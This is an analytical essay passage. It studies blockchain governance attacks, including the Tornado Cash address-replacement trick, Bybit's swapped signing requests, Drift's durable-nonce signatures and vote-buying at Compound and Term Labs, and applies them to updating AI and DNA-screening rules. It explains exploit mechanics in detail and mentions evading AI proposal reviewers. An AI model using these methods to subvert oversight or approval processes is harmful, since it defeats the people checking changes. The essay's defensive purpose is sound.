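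Beanstalk's members now vote through the Snapshot service, with the voting power they held when voting began. Under Beanstalk's *BCM Process*, only a group of nine signers can upgrade the program, and five of them must sign. They are supposed to carry out the members' decisions after checking that the code matches the proposal. The signers can still use the fast route to execute a proposal after 24 hours if more than two-thirds of the votes support it. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Community Multisig* (2022), the original plan for the group, also released signers from having to carry out any result that a flash loan had distorted.

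The signers can change the program without a vote to fix bugs and security flaws, provided they notify members and report afterwards. The contract does not check whether an emergency exists. Most signers are anonymous, and only the founders who selected them and their lawyer know the full list. The new design prevents flash-loan attacks, but five signers acting together can now force through a change, which previously required a billion borrowed dollars.

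### Designs for emergency powers

Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, studied how blockchain projects intervene in emergencies. They could verify the timing and outcome of 52 incidents. Small groups of key holders typically contained an attack in about 30 minutes, and councils with a defined mandate in 60 to 90 minutes. Full votes took days to weeks. The containment rate was 38 percent for key holders, 54 percent for councils and 88 percent for full votes. However, the figure for full votes is based on only five cases, and in some of those somebody had already frozen the money.

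They also propose a formula for the expected cost of an emergency power:

*C* + Σ *p* × (*t* × *d* + *b*)

*C* is the cost of having the power at all, and the sum runs over the possible kinds of attack. For each kind, *p* is its probability, *t* the time needed to contain it, *d* the rate of loss and *b* the disruption the intervention causes. Elem and Talmon think of *C* mainly as lost trust. In a safety agreement, much of *C* would be the risk that someone captures the emergency power, and that risk depends on what the power can do.

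Someone who captures a power that can only pause the system can use it for disruption or blackmail, but not to write new rules. If emergencyCommit had only been able to pause Beanstalk, the attacker could have used the flash loan only to interrupt the program. Beanstalk now has a limited power of this kind. The security firm Hypernative monitors the program and can automatically remove functions when it detects an attack, but only the group of nine signers can add or replace them. Pausing can still harm users by trapping their money and closing their exit window. MakerDAO, another stablecoin issuer, retired its emergency shutdown, and Elem and Talmon cite the danger that someone could trigger such powers maliciously as one reason they are hard to maintain.

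An emergency power to rewrite the program lets its holders repair a flaw as well as contain it. But anyone who captures it can make any change the ordinary amendment procedure allows, without the waiting period.

Expiry dates limit how long a captor can hold a power, but the power can also expire when people need it. Balancer, an exchange, gave its pools pause switches that worked only for a fixed period after launch. When attackers struck in November 2025, the switches in some older pools had expired, and the theft succeeded. The team could still pause newer pools and contained the loss there. Elem and Talmon therefore recommend ending a power only after the code has passed set security milestones, and requiring councils to seek regular renewal.

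ENS, a naming service for blockchain addresses, has a council that can veto proposals with four of eight signatures. Someone who captured the council could cancel every proposal, including one to abolish it. To prevent a permanent deadlock, the contract has let anyone switch off the veto since 24 July 2026, two years after the veto began.

Later ratification works best for actions that people can undo. After a theft of $220 million on the Sui blockchain in May 2025, the operators who process its transactions froze $162 million by refusing to handle the thief's transfers. A vote with 90.9 percent support then authorized an upgrade to recover the money. If the vote had failed, the operators could have lifted the freeze. In the Beanstalk case, a vote against the proposal a week after the theft would have recovered nothing. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026), a specification for the Cardano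 blockchain, still lists as an open question how to ratify, review or reverse emergency actions.

### Arbitrum's Security Council

Arbitrum is a group of blockchains that settle their transactions on Ethereum. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* lets nine of the twelve elected members of Arbitrum's emergency council install any software upgrade without delay, but only in a true security emergency, and they must publish a report afterwards. The ordinary route for such a change takes at least 42 days, uses a vote snapshot and includes an exit window. No organization should have more than three members on the council, because four could block any action.

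The Arbitrum Security Council used this power in October 2025 to change a faulty setting. According to its report, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025), eleven members were available at short notice and made the change about two hours after the first alert.

The action of April 2026 was more contentious. A thief who had robbed KelpDAO, another blockchain project, held 30,765 ether on Arbitrum, worth about $71 million. The Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how the council added a function to a core contract so that it could send a transaction in the thief's name. The council used this function to move the money to a frozen address and then restored the original contract, all in one step. Only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance can release the money. Members largely welcomed the result, but several pointed out that no published criteria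 limit the power. One noted that the council could use the same method to impersonate any address.

A second *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), from May, strongly supports keeping an emergency route. Researchers or staff had found that anyone could send a message that would stop the DAO's approved upgrades from reaching the contract that executes them. The message would take seven days to go through and the ordinary procedure takes 42, so a public vote would have told attackers about the flaw and left them five weeks to use it. The council blocked the message less than three days after learning of the problem. It could also have restored the connection after an attack, so the DAO would not have permanently lost its amendment procedure.

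The DAO can abolish the council's emergency power, but this also takes at least 42 days. Nine council members who wanted to keep the power could install new software before the vote took effect, because the software does not enforce the constitution's ban on doing so. Protection against capture therefore depends on elections, the nine-signature requirement and the council members' reputations. A safer design would prevent emergency upgrades from changing the rules about the council or the DAO's power to remove it.

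### An urgent patch to an AI rule set

Suppose the parties to the DNA agreement learn of a trick that gets dangerous sequences past the verifier. A public vote would advertise the trick for weeks. An emergency body that could only tighten the rules could make the synthesizers refuse every sequence of the affected type that same day. If it acted mistakenly or maliciously, legitimate research would stop, but the parties could lift the restriction later. A hasty loosening is more dangerous because refusing to ratify it later would not recall a pathogen that a synthesizer had already made.

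This supports the compromise of quick tightening and slow loosening. An emergency restriction should last longer than a full amendment takes, because when it lapses, the looser rule returns without a vote. If the ordinary procedure takes 42 days, a 30-day restriction would expire and reopen the vulnerability before the parties could fix it by amendment. But a body that can renew its restrictions indefinitely can block the other parties' work until it gets what it wants, so renewing a restriction should require wider consent than first imposing it.

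A patch to the verifier fits this scheme badly. The new code may reject the known trick but accept something the old code rejected, and nobody may be able to check that within hours. The emergency body could instead keep the old verifier and add a second check, so that a sequence has to pass both. Even a flawed second check cannot make the pair accept a sequence that the old verifier would have rejected, provided that the new code cannot interfere with the old. The patched verifier can then go through the ordinary procedure.

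Some emergencies call for loosening the rules, such as when they block a vaccine during an outbreak. The parties could then approve only the one sequence the vaccine makers need, with more signatures than tightening the rules requires, and leave the general rule unchanged. A mistake could still be irreversible, but anyone trying to capture the procedure would have to obtain those signatures again for every further sequence.

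## The Tornado Cash takeover of 2023 and proposals that hide what they do

Beanstalk's attacker borrowed enough votes to pass a hostile proposal. In May 2023, another attacker persuaded members of the Tornado Cash DAO to pass a proposal, then replaced the code they had approved.

The DAO governed Tornado Cash, a service on Ethereum that pools deposits so that outsiders can't match them to withdrawals. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, alleging money laundering. Holders of its governance token, TORN, lock their tokens in a vault to vote. 0xvj explains in a blog post on the attack that each proposal is a contract at its own address. If the members approve it, the governance contract runs the code at that address with its own powers, so the code can change anything the governance contract stores, including the record of how many votes each member has.

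### The switch

About a week before the attack, someone created a number of addresses and locked zero TORN from each. Rekt's *Tornado Cash Governance* reports that observers dismissed this as a failed exploit attempt. A later proposal called for penalizing certain relayers, operators who pass on users' withdrawals, for cheating. Its author claimed it used the same logic as an earlier proposal the members had accepted. But the new proposal had an extra function, emergencyStop, which could erase the contract. The name made the function look like a safety feature, and the proposal passed on 20 May.

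The attacker then erased the approved code, put different code at the same address and executed the proposal. The new code credited 10,000 TORN to each of the prepared addresses. This gave the attacker about 1.2 million votes, compared with about 700,000 legitimate ones.

The false votes counted as locked tokens, so the attacker could exchange them for real TORN from the vault. The Block's *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance* (2023) reports that the attacker took 483,000 TORN and had sold 379,000 of them for about $680,000 by the next day. OpenZeppelin (2023) puts the theft at about $750,000, and Fortune (2023) at more than $1 million by the end of the week.

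The attacker could not touch the main pools, which held about $275 million, because nobody could upgrade their contracts. A smaller pool called Nova, on another blockchain, was upgradeable and held about $900,000. Blockworks' *Hijacker’s Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?* notes that upgrades to Nova had a seven-day timelock, which gave its users time to withdraw.

### Why the address kept its approval

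The members had in effect approved an address, much as a board might approve "the document in locker 12". Ethereum had two instructions for creating a contract, and each computed the new address differently:

CREATE: address = hash(creator's address, creator's count)

CREATE2: address = hash(a constant, creator's address, chosen number, setup code)

The count goes up each time the creator makes a contract. The attacker combined the two instructions as follows:

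1. A factory contract used CREATE2 to make a second contract, the deployer.
2. The deployer used CREATE to make the harmless proposal contract.
3. After the vote, the attacker erased both the proposal contract and the deployer, which reset the deployer's count.
4. The factory made the deployer again with the same number and setup code, so it got its old address back.
5. The deployer used CREATE to make a contract with hostile code. Its address and count were the same as the first time, so the new contract got the approved address.

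The trick works because the formula CREATE uses to compute a contract's address does not include the contract's code. Yajin Zhou of the security firm BlockSec, quoted by Rekt, explains that using CREATE2 directly for a contract that could erase itself would have raised suspicion. Dedaub's *Removal of SELFDESTRUCT* (2023), a study for the Ethereum Foundation, says a casual reader would not have suspected a contract made with CREATE. To rule out the trick, a voter had to check how the proposal contract was made, then how its creator was made, and so on back to an ordinary user account.

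### The proposal to undo the takeover

On 21 May the attacker submitted a proposal to reverse the changes. CoinDesk (2023) reports that the proposal would reset the attacker's TORN to zero and that the token's price rose 10 percent on the news. The members had good reason to suspect another trick, but the attacker had enough votes to pass the proposal without their support.

The attacker's proposal to hand back control passed on 26 May with 517,000 votes in favor and none against, and The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023) expected it to be executed a day later. According to ForkLog, it rolled back the changes and returned control to the community. Fortune said it was unclear whether the attacker would return any of the stolen tokens. The members had no lawful way to take back their amendment procedure, so they depended on the attacker to return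 it. The attacker may have done so to raise the price of the remaining TORN.

### Three gaps

A proposal can mislead voters even if every vote is honest. One way is for its description to differ from its code. In July 2022, an attacker submitted a proposal to YAM, another DAO, with a description copied from an earlier proposal about returning rewards to the organization. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* that the code would have made the attacker the owner of the governance contract, and they list the attack as blocked.

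Most mismatches between a proposal's description and its code are probably innocent. Ma and colleagues examined 25,051 proposals and found that about 90 percent lacked a complete and consistent account of what the code did. Usually the description didn't mention the code at all, and they found none that denied something the code did. Eight of the 13 attacks they studied also had no description of the code, so those attackers did not need to lie about it.

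The second gap is between the code people review and the code the machine executes. Tornado Cash is the clearest example, although the proposal's description was also misleading. Pahari and colleagues attribute attacks that use disguised proposals to poor diligence and don't count them among those a better governance mechanism would have prevented. A diligent reader could have noticed the emergencyStop function by comparing the proposal with the earlier one. But the governance contract could also have checked whether the code had changed, which would have stopped the attack even if every voter had missed the function.

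The third gap is between the code and its effect in the live system. Beanstalk's new deposit types may be an example, since their code could work as described and still make the old emergency route unsafe.

Errors of this kind can stay hidden for a long time. OpenZeppelin describes a contract from a predecessor of Yearn Finance, an investment service, that relied on the wrong one of two similarly named tokens. The contract ran for more than a thousand days before an attacker used the mistake to steal $11 million in April 2023. An amendment could introduce the same kind of error, though this contract was not an amendment.

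### How common replaceable code was

Ma and colleagues examined the governance contracts of 16,427 DAOs on nine blockchains. They traced the chain of creators behind each contract and checked whether someone could erase the contract and put new code at the same address. They found one such contract. Proposals also called 140 addresses whose creation involved CREATE2, but none of the contracts at those addresses could erase itself.

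Developers usually had easier ways to keep control. In 555 of the DAOs, an address other than the governance contract controlled some privileged functions. In one, a developer could change the voting period and the number of votes needed to submit a proposal. Some of these addresses may belong to legitimate guardians, but Ma and colleagues found that few DAOs documented who held these powers.

Dedaub searched about ten months of Ethereum activity up to May 2023 and found 735 cases in which someone erased a contract and later created another at the same address. CREATE2 was used about 8.5 million times in the same period. The method is rare partly because erasing a contract also erases its records, as *Characterizing Ethereum Upgradable Smart Contracts and Their Security Implications* (2024) points out. That makes it awkward for ordinary upgrades, but a proposal contract has few records worth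 keeping.

Ethereum has since blocked the method used against Tornado Cash. A change called EIP-6780 lets a contract erase its code only in the transaction that created it. EVM Threat Models dates the change to March 2024 and warns that some networks built on Ethereum may not have adopted it. TRON, a separate blockchain, later put the same rule to a vote.

A narrow version of the trick is still possible. *EIP-8246* (Bylica, 2026) proposes a further change to self-destruction but would still let someone put new code at an address emptied in the transaction that created it. An attacker could use this to get past a check that a new proposal contains code, but anyone who looked during the vote would find the address empty. For the attack to succeed, voters would have to approve a proposal with no code to read, as they were asked to do at Beanstalk.

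Proxies remain a more serious problem. If members approve a proxy, whoever controls its forwarding address can change that address after the vote. EIP-6780 does not prevent this, because the change does not require erasing any code.

### Hashes, builds and simulations

Hash pinning directly addresses the second gap. The governance contract stores a hash of the approved code and, just before execution, compares it with the hash of the code at the address. EVM Research similarly recommends checking the code at execution as well as at approval. At Tornado Cash, the hostile code would have had a different hash, so execution would have failed.

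However, the hash of a proxy stays the same when its owner changes the forwarding address. The parties would therefore have to pin every contract the proposal can call and any stored values that affect what the proposal does, or forbid proposals from relying on anything that can change.

A hash is useful to voters only if they know which source code it represents. With a reproducible build, anyone can compile the published source and get identical machine code. Pahari and colleagues describe how Etherscan, a website for inspecting Ethereum, compiles the source that DAOs publish and compares the result with the deployed code. This catches a developer who publishes one program and deploys another. It could not protect Tornado Cash's voters from a later replacement of the deployed code, and source that matches can still be harmful.

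Simulation helps with the first gap and part of the third. A reviewer copies the current state of the blockchain, runs the proposal on the copy and lists what changed. Simulating the YAM proposal would have shown that it transferred the governance contract to a new owner. At Tornado Cash, a simulation during the vote would have shown only penalties for relayers. A second simulation shortly before execution might not have helped, because an attacker can install new code and execute it in one transaction.

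Code can also behave differently in a simulation, for instance by staying harmless until a certain date. Even without an attacker, a simulation's result depends on the conditions the reviewer chooses. OpenZeppelin describes a flaw in Silo Finance, a lending service, that appeared only in markets where at least one token had no deposits, so a simulation using a busy market would probably have missed it.

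### Checked summaries and paid reviewers

A machine-checked summary would state the limits of a change, such as "no account gains votes without depositing tokens", and a program would confirm that the change stays within them. If the governance system had also enforced that limit during execution, it could have stopped the Tornado Cash takeover even after the proposal's code had changed. The check would have to run where the proposal could not alter it, since a proposal with the governance contract's full powers could otherwise switch it off.

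*SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024) discusses a related design that holds outgoing payments for a period such as 24 hours and reverses those that break set conditions. The paper warns that such conditions are hard to get right. A summary protects only the properties somebody thought to include, and for a complicated rule set, those may be a small part of what matters.

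Independent reviewers can look for problems that nobody has listed. Ronghui Gu, a co-founder of CertiK, told Fortune that outside audits of proposals were necessary but slow and expensive, and that the industry had no such practice in 2023. Feichtinger and colleagues write that audits focus on code faults, while many real attacks exploit voters' behavior or the distribution of votes.

An attacker can also submit so many proposals that reviewers stop checking them. At Synthetify, a DAO on another blockchain, an attacker submitted more than 20 worthless proposals over two months and saw that nobody else voted on them. The attacker then hid a theft in another proposal, which passed without opposition. Charging proposers for review would discourage this, but it would also make it harder for poorer members to propose anything.

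Automated reviewers could make proposals easier to check. Ma and colleagues built a tool that uses language models to find actions in a proposal's code that its description leaves out. On a sample of 1,500 functions, it found 87 percent of those that the descriptions omitted, and 81 percent of its warnings were correct. It flagged all 13 real attacks, but about 90 percent of all proposals were faulty by the same standard, so a warning alone was weak evidence of an attack.

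Today's models are much better at reading code than the ones in that tool, so its error rates are probably out of date. Attackers can use the new models too, and can keep rewriting a proposal until a public reviewing tool no longer flags it. *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat* (Faridi, 2026) reports a more recent case from live monitoring, in which the exchange Binance detected a suspicious proposal aimed at a treasury of about $1.2 million, less than 48 hours before it could take effect. Binance helped stop it, but the case does not show how many hidden effects such monitoring misses, or how well AI reviewers perform.

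### The same gaps in an AI rule update

The signers of a DNA agreement might receive an update described as a faster way to screen short sequences. If the code also exempts sequences below a certain length, the update weakens the screening in a way its description doesn't disclose. Requiring a complete list of changes would help only if someone compared the list with the code.

The signers would probably read source code, while the synthesizer would run a compiled version. If they sign the exact compiled file, as in Petrie and Aarne's scheme for AI chips, they still need a reproducible build to connect it with the source. A screen could also show them one file while they sign another. Their signatures also don't cover anything the program retrieves from elsewhere. If the synthesizer looks up dangerous sequences in an online list, whoever maintains the list can remove an entry without a new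 signature.

An amendment's effect on what the system accepts is harder to check, partly because a rule's meaning can change while its text stays the same. Running the old and new systems on the past year's orders would expose some of the ways the new one is weaker, but someone hiding an exemption could design it for a sequence that no customer has ordered yet.

The parties could make this kind of concealment harder by limiting ordinary updates to changing a number within an agreed range or adding a check. Replacing the whole verifier would require slower review and more signatures, because an exemption could be hidden anywhere in it.

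## The Bybit and Drift thefts and the limits of multisignature approval

On 21 February 2025, three authorized signers at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved a transaction that looked like a routine transfer but gave attackers control of a wallet. The attackers took more than $1.4 billion from it. On 1 April 2026, attackers took about $295 million from Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, after members of its security council signed transactions that handed over control. Both companies relied on k-of-n approval, and in both cases the attackers obtained the required number of valid signatures.

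### What Bybit's signers saw and signed

Bybit kept the money in a cold wallet, whose keys stay offline. The wallet was a smart contract from the company Safe, and Bybit's signers approved transactions through Safe's website. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) reports that attackers compromised a Safe developer's laptop and hijacked session tokens, which let them into Safe's cloud account without a fresh login. They altered a script that the website sent to users' browsers. The security firm Sygnia found no break-in at Bybit itself, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*.

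Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, took the script apart. It behaved normally for everyone except Bybit. When a Bybit signer approved a transfer from the cold wallet, the script did the following:

1. It saved a copy of the transfer the signer intended.
2. It replaced the transfer with a different instruction and sent that to the signer's device for signature.
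3. It attached the signature to the saved copy and passed both on to the other signers.

The other signers therefore saw the intended transfer on the website. Safe's server apparently accepted signatures that did not match the transfer they came with, and it now rejects such signatures.

Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. In his account, summarized in CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, he checked the website's address and the details on the screen looked correct, but he did not check them on his Ledger, the separate device that held his key. Doing so might not have revealed the fraud. Rivas and colleagues compared how a wallet would display the real and the false request, and both consisted largely of unreadable code. The most important difference was in the field for the type of operation, which held a 1 where Bybit's transfers usually had a 0. Even that was weak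 evidence of fraud, because Bybit had signed a legitimate request with a 1 five weeks earlier.

The value 1 in the transaction's operation field made the wallet run code from the attackers' contract on the wallet's own storage. The contract's only function was named "transfer", like the function for a token payment, but it overwrote the first entry in the wallet's storage and moved no tokens. Bybit's wallet was a proxy, and that entry held the address of its logic contract. After the change, the wallet ran the attackers' program, which let them withdraw everything.

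The wallet accepted the same three signatures for making a payment and for replacing its own rules, so every routine payment was an opportunity to slip in an amendment. Rivas and colleagues argue that a simpler wallet that could only make payments would have met Bybit's needs and could have shown its signers readable requests.

### How Drift's council gave up control

Drift's security council had five members, and any two could change the exchange's settings or appoint a new administrator. Drift's preliminary account, published in April 2026, describes a six-month deception. People posing as a trading firm met Drift's contributors at conferences in several countries, worked with them on a joint product and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. One contributor may have infected a device by copying the firm's code, and another by installing an app that the firm presented as its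 wallet.

How this produced the signatures is less certain. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) concludes that the attackers misled the signers about what they were signing rather than stealing their keys. *Drift Protocol*, a report by Nexus Mutual, which covers cryptocurrency losses, says the attackers used the infected devices to obtain the approvals. Drift's *Recovery Plan for Affected Users* (2026) says the forensic firm Mandiant confirmed that the attackers had ties to North Korea, but it does not say what Mandiant learned about the signers' screens. The difference affects the remedy, because a clearer description helps a signer who misreads a request, but malware can falsify the description too.

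The attackers also needed a way to save signatures for later use. A Solana transaction normally includes a code from a recent block, and the network rejects the transaction once that code is about 90 seconds old. A durable nonce replaces the code with a stored value that stays the same until someone deliberately advances it. The signed transaction then has no time limit, and BlockSec notes that a signer cannot revoke it unless whoever controls the stored value advances that value.

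On 23 March, four durable nonce accounts appeared on the blockchain, two of them linked to council members. BlockSec infers that the attackers had two signatures by then. Four days later, Drift switched to a new council configuration because of a change in membership, and the switch invalidated the earlier signatures. By 30 March, another account had appeared, linked to a member of the new council, and the attackers apparently had two valid signatures again.

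They used them on 1 April, about a minute after Drift had made a test withdrawal. Four Pillars, a research firm, reconstructed the two transactions. One proposed a new administrator and recorded the first approval. The other recorded the second approval and put the change into effect immediately.

As administrators, the attackers used one transaction to make the exchange accept as collateral a nearly worthless token they had created, take the token's price from a source they controlled, and raise the withdrawal limits on real assets. They could then borrow real assets against the token, even though the program still applied its lending formula correctly. An edit to an AI agreement's world model could have the same effect.

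Early reports put the loss at $285 million. Drift later published a table that totals $295.7 million. Nearly all of the difference is 125,000 SOL (Solana's own currency), which Rekt's *Drift Protocol* omits from its list.

### The threshold and the missing delay

At the time of the theft, an approved change at Drift took effect immediately. TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In $285 Million Heist* says the migration of 27 March removed an earlier delay. Choudhury (2026), in *Inside the Drift Exploit*, gives that delay as "typically 24 to 72 hours", which may be a general figure for such systems rather than Drift's own setting. Choudhury's employer, Range, sells security tools for multisignature groups.

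The threshold is less certain. Rekt says the migration lowered it from three signatures to two and replaced four of the five signers, but BlockSec says two signatures were already enough on 23 March. Drift's preliminary account and recovery plan don't settle either point.

If the delay did end on 27 March, then five days before the theft Drift used its own lawful procedure to remove its best chance of stopping it. None of these accounts says that the attackers arranged the change. They may simply have watched the blockchain and adapted.

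### Several signatures, one failure

k-of-n approval protects against capture on the assumption that signers fail independently. An attacker who steals one key or fools one person should have to start again with the next. But if a single deception can fool every signer with probability *c*, the attacker succeeds at least that often, however high *k* is.

Bybit's signers each had a separate key, but they all relied on the same website to see what they were signing, so compromising one laptop at an outside company was enough to deceive them all. Any additional signer using that website would have seen the same false transfer. The last signer may also be less careful because colleagues seem to have checked the request already, though nobody has shown that this happened at Bybit.

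At Drift, the common link was the false trading firm's relationships with several contributors, who had reason to trust it after months of work together. BlockSec suggests that the migration also helped the attackers, because council members expect unusual administrative requests during one. A shared adviser could cause a similar failure without any false display. If every signer asks the same engineer whether a request is safe, that engineer's mistake or dishonesty can lead them all to sign.

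The low threshold made Drift an easier target. When two of five signatures are enough, attackers need to fool only the two most careless members, and a larger council with the same threshold gives them more people to choose from. Rekt lists comparable services with stricter rules, such as Kamino, which required five of ten signatures and a 12-hour delay. Nexus Mutual argues that a three-signature threshold would have changed the outcome at Drift. The attackers would have needed one more signature, but Bybit's attackers obtained three, and Drift's attackers apparently took only three days to replace the signatures they lost.

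### Separate devices and readable requests

Drift plans to give signers devices used only for signing, have someone check each transaction outside the main signing interface, and limit who knows the signers' identities. A dedicated device would probably have kept the false firm's code and app away from the signing process. The outside check helps only if its software decodes the transaction itself instead of repeating the main interface's description. If all the signers use the same second program, attackers must compromise two programs, no matter how many signers there are. Signers would be more independent if they used programs from different suppliers, but there would be more software to maintain and more false alarms when the displays disagree.

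Readable signing requests are hard to provide. Ethereum's EIP-712 standard lets a device show the labelled fields of a message, but Rivas and colleagues point out that it cannot decode one instruction nested inside another, which is where Bybit's attackers put theirs. Decoding it might have made matters worse, because the signers would have seen a "transfer" of zero tokens. The signers needed a statement of the effect, such as "this replaces the wallet's program", which a simulation on independent software could have produced.

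Rivas and colleagues also suggest an internal service that checks transactions against a company's policies. But at Bybit, anyone who held the three signatures could submit them, and the attackers did so themselves. Such a service could have blocked the theft only if the wallet had also required its approval.

### Expiry, delay and an outside veto

Fortune's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million from Solana* (2026) quotes Drift's description of "a novel attack involving durable nonces". The weakness was already known by the day after the Bybit theft, when the security firm OtterSec (2025) published a signing procedure that depended on avoiding durable nonces. Signers first make sure that none of them has a durable nonce account. One then signs and submits a transaction, and the group waits two minutes for any hidden signature to expire. If nothing unexpected appears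 on the blockchain, the next person signs.

Expiry would have made the Drift attack harder to hide. Without durable nonces, the attackers would have had to submit each approval within about 90 seconds. Unless they could fool two members at almost the same time, a half-approved transfer of control would have been visible on the public record while they tried to fool the second member. Expiry does not protect against signatures that attackers can use immediately, as happened at Bybit.

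A delay that starts after the last signature covers both situations if someone is watching. Four Pillars recommends at least 48 hours for Drift's most powerful operations, and Nexus Mutual thinks 24 to 48 hours would have given people a chance to detect the takeover. Drift's own response time gives a rough minimum for the delay. The attackers took control at about 16:05 UTC, and Drift paused the exchange almost two and a half hours later, at 18:31. By then its funds were visibly disappearing, and people would probably take longer to notice a pending change of administrator. Any change that removes or shortens the delay should also be subject to the existing delay. Otherwise, an attacker who has fooled the signers could get them to abolish it first.

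A long delay on every payment would have held up Bybit customers' withdrawals. A delay only on replacing the wallet's program would have caused very little disruption, but the wallet would have had to handle that operation differently from a payment.

A delay helps little if nobody can act during it. The original signers might cancel a change once they realize their mistake, but whatever misled them may still be misleading them. An outside veto holder might catch a mistake the signers missed if it has its own experts and reads the pending change with its own software.

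### Solana's plan to retire durable nonces

Drift has decided to disable durable nonces for its signers, and Solana's developers are considering removing them for everyone. *Solana weighs durable nonce removal after Drift exploit* (Brooks, 2026) describes a proposal, SIMD-0723, that would require every transaction to include a code from a recent block. The change would take effect no earlier than 5 May 2027, and only once a replacement exists. Users would have about six months to migrate.

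People who sign offline would be the most inconvenienced. Anza's *Durable Transaction Nonces* says Solana's developers introduced the feature because custodians, who hold other people's assets, needed more than two minutes to produce a signature. Some keep their keys on machines that never connect to a network, so a person has to carry each signed transaction to another computer. Solana also lists legal reviews, overnight payrolls and approvals by officers in Tokyo and New York as uses for the feature. If the replacement is inconvenient, some custodians might move their keys to connected machines, where they would be protected from old signatures but exposed to ordinary theft.

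Brooks mentions possible replacements that would let programs on the blockchain manage long-lived approvals. Each application would then have to handle revocation itself, and some would probably do it badly. A signature that lasts a few days and that its signer can cancel would suit most of the uses Solana lists.

### An AI rule update from one secretariat

Suppose five states govern a set of AI rules, and any three can amend them. One technical secretariat writes each update, explains it to the governments and runs the signing software. The secretariat has no vote, but whoever controls its computers might get three signatures with one false description. A state that wanted looser rules could find it easier to infiltrate the secretariat than to persuade two other governments.

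Suppose also that states A and B have laboratories that rebuild and test every update, while C, D and E rely on the secretariat. C, D and E can then pass an update that none of them has independently checked. If *d* signers rely on the secretariat, the threshold must be at least *d* + 1 to guarantee that at least one signer has checked the update itself. Here the threshold would have to be four, which would also let any two states block an update. Helping C build a laboratory would allow the threshold to stay at three. Even then, the laboratories would not be fully independent if they all used the same AI model to review the code.

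Under Petrie and Aarne's scheme for AI chips, someone could store signatures for later use, as Drift's attackers did. Governments need far longer than 90 seconds to review an update, but each signature could still expire, perhaps after 60 days, and name the version that the update replaces. A state should be able to cancel its signature until the update takes effect, and any change in the list of signers should void the signatures collected so far.

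A two-week delay after the last signature would give the states that had not signed time to run their own tests. A veto holder with its own technical staff could cancel the update if its staff found a hidden exemption. An urgent restriction could skip the delay if it only added a check to the existing ones.

The machine that counts signatures cannot detect whether three governments each reviewed an update or copied one another. The parties could require each government to submit sealed test results before seeing anyone else's. They could also let an outside auditor occasionally circulate a flawed update, in a format that no device would install, and record which governments object.

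## Compound, Term Labs and the price of a voting majority

The attackers at Bybit and Drift deceived people who had the power to approve changes. Where votes are for sale, an attacker can buy that power instead. In July 2024, a group of buyers did this at Compound, a lending DAO on Ethereum. Two hostile proposals had already failed, and a third looked likely to fail until the last 34 minutes of voting, when it received 563,591 votes in favor and passed.

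### How the third Compound proposal passed

Pahari and colleagues traced the votes to 29 addresses. Over four months, these addresses had collected more than 560,000 governance tokens through four exchanges, mainly KuCoin and Bybit. They had also borrowed 118,089 from Compound's lending service. Members of Compound's forum suspected that the group held about 325,000 tokens, less than half of the true total.

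The proposal received 682,191 votes in favor and won by fewer than 50,000. The late votes nearly equal the number of tokens that came through the exchanges, and the earlier votes in favor nearly equal the number borrowed. The group may therefore have voted openly with its borrowed tokens and held the purchased ones until the end.

Late voting works because nearly every DAO shows a running tally. A member who sees a proposal losing has little reason to pay the transaction fee to vote against it. At Compound, fewer votes opposed each successive proposal, probably because members expected the third to fail like the first two. Still, more than 630,000 votes opposed the third, so members could have defeated it with a modest extra effort if they had known it was needed.

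Nobody had the power to cancel the proposal after it passed. Pahari and colleagues argue that the late votes and the strong opposition on the forum would have justified a veto, and that the group might not have tried if someone had held that power. Compound's members later voted to appoint a veto holder, who could cancel a proposal passed by late votes but could not prevent late voting.

Some DAOs try to prevent last-minute voting attacks. Angle, Origin and Frax extend the vote by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late. An attacker can avoid the extension by reaching the quorum early and holding back the remaining votes, though this reveals part of the attacker's strength. On the last day, Lido accepts only votes against a proposal, so a late bloc can defeat a proposal but not pass one. In a safety agreement, this rule would work well for amendments that loosen restrictions, but it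 would also let a late bloc defeat an urgent new restriction without giving supporters a chance to respond.

Illuvium, another DAO, encrypts votes until voting ends. Members can't see whether their side is winning, so they have more reason to vote. But they also can't see a hostile bloc forming. Pahari and colleagues note that encrypting votes held on a blockchain can also be expensive.

### Half an ether for control of Term Labs' vaults

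Compound's attackers needed hundreds of thousands of tokens, but the attacker who won control of vaults run by the lending company Term Labs on 23 August 2026 spent only about half an ether. That attacker took about $8.5 million.

The vaults pooled customers' deposits. Anmol (2026) explains in *Term Labs $8.5M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)* that depositors could vote only after converting their vault shares into a separate governance token, and almost none of them did. The attacker acquired a majority of the few votes in existence and passed a routine-looking proposal that disabled the delay on the vaults' transactions. The attacker then drained six vaults. The loss was nearly 68 percent of the $12.45 million in Term's vaults, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Ethereum based DeFi Lending Protocol Term Finance Suffers Setback*.

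The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026) reports that Term delayed vault proposals for seven days so that depositors could veto hostile ones. But few depositors had claimed their votes, so there was little reason to expect them to watch for proposals to veto.

Term Labs' early statements confirmed the attack but did not explain how it worked. The first, quoted in Rekt's *Term Labs*, acknowledged "a governance exploit impacting Term vaults" and promised details later. The Defiant's *Term Finance Permanently Shuts Meta Vaults After Exploit* describes an update in which Term Labs kept withdrawals open and promised to explore ways to cover any shortfall, without saying how much money was left.

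The account of the cheaply bought majority therefore comes from outside analysts and may be incomplete. Soon after the theft, DeFiprime's *Term Finance* pointed out that nobody had explained why an unprivileged address could queue a type of change normally reserved for a vault's manager. If the permissions were faulty, buying votes was only part of the attack.

### Neutron in maintenance mode

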